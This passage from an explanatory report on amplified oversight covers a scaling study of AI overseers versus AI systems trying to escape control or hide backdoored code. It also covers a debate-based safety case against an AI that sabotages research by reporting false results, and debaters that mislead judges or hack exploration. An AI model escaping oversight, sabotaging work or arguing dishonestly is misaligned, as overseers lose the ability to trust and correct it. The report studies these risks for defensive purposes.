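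The same problem applies to M, because nobody has labels for its answers either. If the judge has a bias that affects many of the paths, M will have it too. But people can gain reasons to trust M from questions they can check, and researchers could run something like M in full on very small questions to see whether debate reaches the same answers.

### How oversight scales with ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT, measures whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve, which a single accuracy figure does not show. It treats oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to escape the Guard's control. Many language models played both roles against each other. The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as Guard and another as Houdini, then compared these with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people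 choose between different chatbots' answers.

They expected each model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once there was nothing more to learn. A simple counting game, for which the models wrote programs to play on their behalf, roughly followed this pattern. The researchers then fitted lines to four games that resemble oversight more closely:

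| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A gap of 400 points on Chatbot Arena means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

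The success rates are estimates for a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Adding steps narrows the gap in strength between each overseer and the model it oversees, but the chain fails if any step does. If each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 73% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

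Debate scores higher than the other games mostly because it is easier to win by chance. As the researchers point out, a judge who tossed a coin would pick the right debater half the time, whereas a player acting at random would almost never win the other games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than guessing.

The slopes of the lines are more encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not become harder to judge. The pattern was worse in Backdoor Code, where the Houdini gained more from general ability than the Guard did. Even there, stronger models were more likely to write faults that worked but did not hide them any better. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra intelligence than the system it oversees.

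They also want safety researchers to state failure rates, as other industries do. US regulators, for example, want the chance of core damage at a nuclear plant to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. If one failure of oversight could cause a permanent loss of control, even a low rate would add up. With a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 69 repetitions.

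None of the four success rates is an estimate of that risk in the real world. The researchers told models to act deceptively rather than training them to. They measured single steps of oversight and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the straight lines continue and that the steps are independent, but a model that fooled one overseer might well fool the next in the same way. The study's main contribution is a method that developers could apply to more realistic tests, including the training of debaters.

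### A safety case based on debate

Developers eventually have to decide whether the combined evidence justifies using a system. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Several AI companies, including Google DeepMind, have committed to producing safety cases or similar documents for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds.

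Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a safety case could make: the system is unable to cause severe harm, its overseers can catch harmful actions in time, its training gave it the right incentives, or researchers understand its inner workings well enough to certify it. Amplified oversight mainly supports the third argument, though it can also help overseers catch harmful actions. For current models, it can be enough to argue that they are unable to cause severe harm, but Shah and colleagues expect that this may soon change.

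Buhl and colleagues, all affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out what an argument from incentives would need if developers trained a system through debate. Their imaginary system is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company, where it might sabotage the research by reporting false results. It receives a question that would take a person one or two weeks, works on it for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. To show that this is safe, they would have to defend four claims:

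1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment, because the developers keep training the system through debate as it works.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim allows for imperfect oversight. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is as hostile as its training allows and that every remaining error does the most damage it could. If the system takes 10,000 actions and at most 0.1% of them are bad, it can take up to ten bad actions. This is acceptable if serious sabotage would take 50 bad actions, but not if one would be enough. The argument therefore applies only to what they call low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions can't do much harm before the next round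 of training.

The developers check the finished paper more thoroughly by having a version of the model debate it several times, and they use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate and the debates were independent, about 0.03% of false papers would pass five. But a paper that exploited a consistent bias in the judge could pass all five as easily as one.

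Most of the argument still needs evidence. To support the first claim, developers would have to rule out exploration hacking. The second claim relies on judges without large systematic errors and on prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee for honest debaters covers only stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest things to get. They also note that their chosen protocol lacks cross-examination, so a debater might use one term in two senses without being caught. They left some evidence boxes in their diagrams blank, and they do not think anyone could currently make a strong case this way.

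This answer is more useful than a single accuracy figure because it shows which missing results matter. For example, a higher score on a reading test would support only part of the second claim and none of the other three.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the way AI researchers have adapted safety cases. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify hazards and reduce them. Research on alignment safety cases has instead tended to produce arguments after development, to justify deployment. The criticism applies only in part to the debate sketch, which Buhl and colleagues wrote before any such system existed and used to identify the research developers would need first. But they started from a training method and asked what it could justify, rather than starting with everything that could go wrong, as an engineer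 normally would.

### Whether results on current models carry over

All the experimental evidence comes from models weaker than those Google DeepMind ultimately wants to use amplified oversight on. A sceptic can object that no result on today's models could show that debate will work on far stronger ones. A much more capable debater might find a way to mislead judges that no current model can use and no researcher has imagined.

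Shah and colleagues assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If so, developers would not need an oversight method that works on arbitrarily powerful systems. They could test their method on each generation of models, find where it was starting to fail, and repair it before the next.

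The assumption allows for some unexpected jumps in capability, provided they are rare enough to deal with one at a time, affect narrow skills more than general ability, and do not take a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably.

Shah and colleagues support this assumption with evidence from AI and other technologies. Grace and colleagues searched the historical record and found several sudden advances equal to more than a century of earlier progress, but concluded that such events were uncommon. Scores on broad AI tests have also been fairly predictable. In one study, researchers could forecast them across a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Scores on single tasks are less regular, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from chance-level to over 90% accuracy in one step. They consider the evidence for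 the assumption relatively robust, but accept that some abilities may appear only once a model passes a threshold.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that tests on current models are worthless. It is a weaker reason to expect a warning before debate fails, because the assumption is about what models can do, and the success of oversight may change less smoothly. Training reinforces whichever arguments win, so it favours honesty if honest arguments win 52% of debates. If a slightly more capable model can make dishonest arguments win 52% instead, training favours lying, so a small change in ability could produce a large change in behaviour. Elasky and colleagues also found that the size of the ability gap did not predict where debate would help, so even if capability rises smoothly, it may be a poor guide to the judge's accuracy.

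Developers also need to be able to detect when judges are getting worse. If each new generation of models is better than the experts at more tasks, fewer questions will have reliable golden labels to test judges against. Planted errors and delayed outcomes would then become more important.

Developers may also have little time to react. Approximate continuity describes progress relative to research effort, and Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will soon do much of that research itself. Several generations of models could then arrive in quick succession. In that case, Shah and colleagues expect to hand more of the safety work to AI, but developers would have to judge whether the AI had done it honestly. Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case to address this problem.

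### Demonstrations on real work

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues described demonstrations that they hoped would lead to widespread use of amplified oversight within a few years. AI systems would debate difficult coding problems or the accuracy of factual claims, and human experts would judge the debates. More ambitiously, they imagined AI systems debating the best design for a carbon-capture technology, with scientists choosing an approach they might not have been able to develop without help.

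Google DeepMind has since published parts of such a demonstration in separate studies. Its fact-checking study used real answers from Gemini, but had neither expert judges nor trained debaters. Its 2026 experiment trained debaters, but a language model judged them. OpenAI's work on CriticGPT came closer to everyday use, with experienced programmers as reviewers, but it had no opposing debater.

A demonstration of the kind Shah and colleagues described would combine these parts, with experts judging trained debaters on work the experts could not assess alone. As of July 2026, the company's amplified oversight group had not yet published its latest debate experiments, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.
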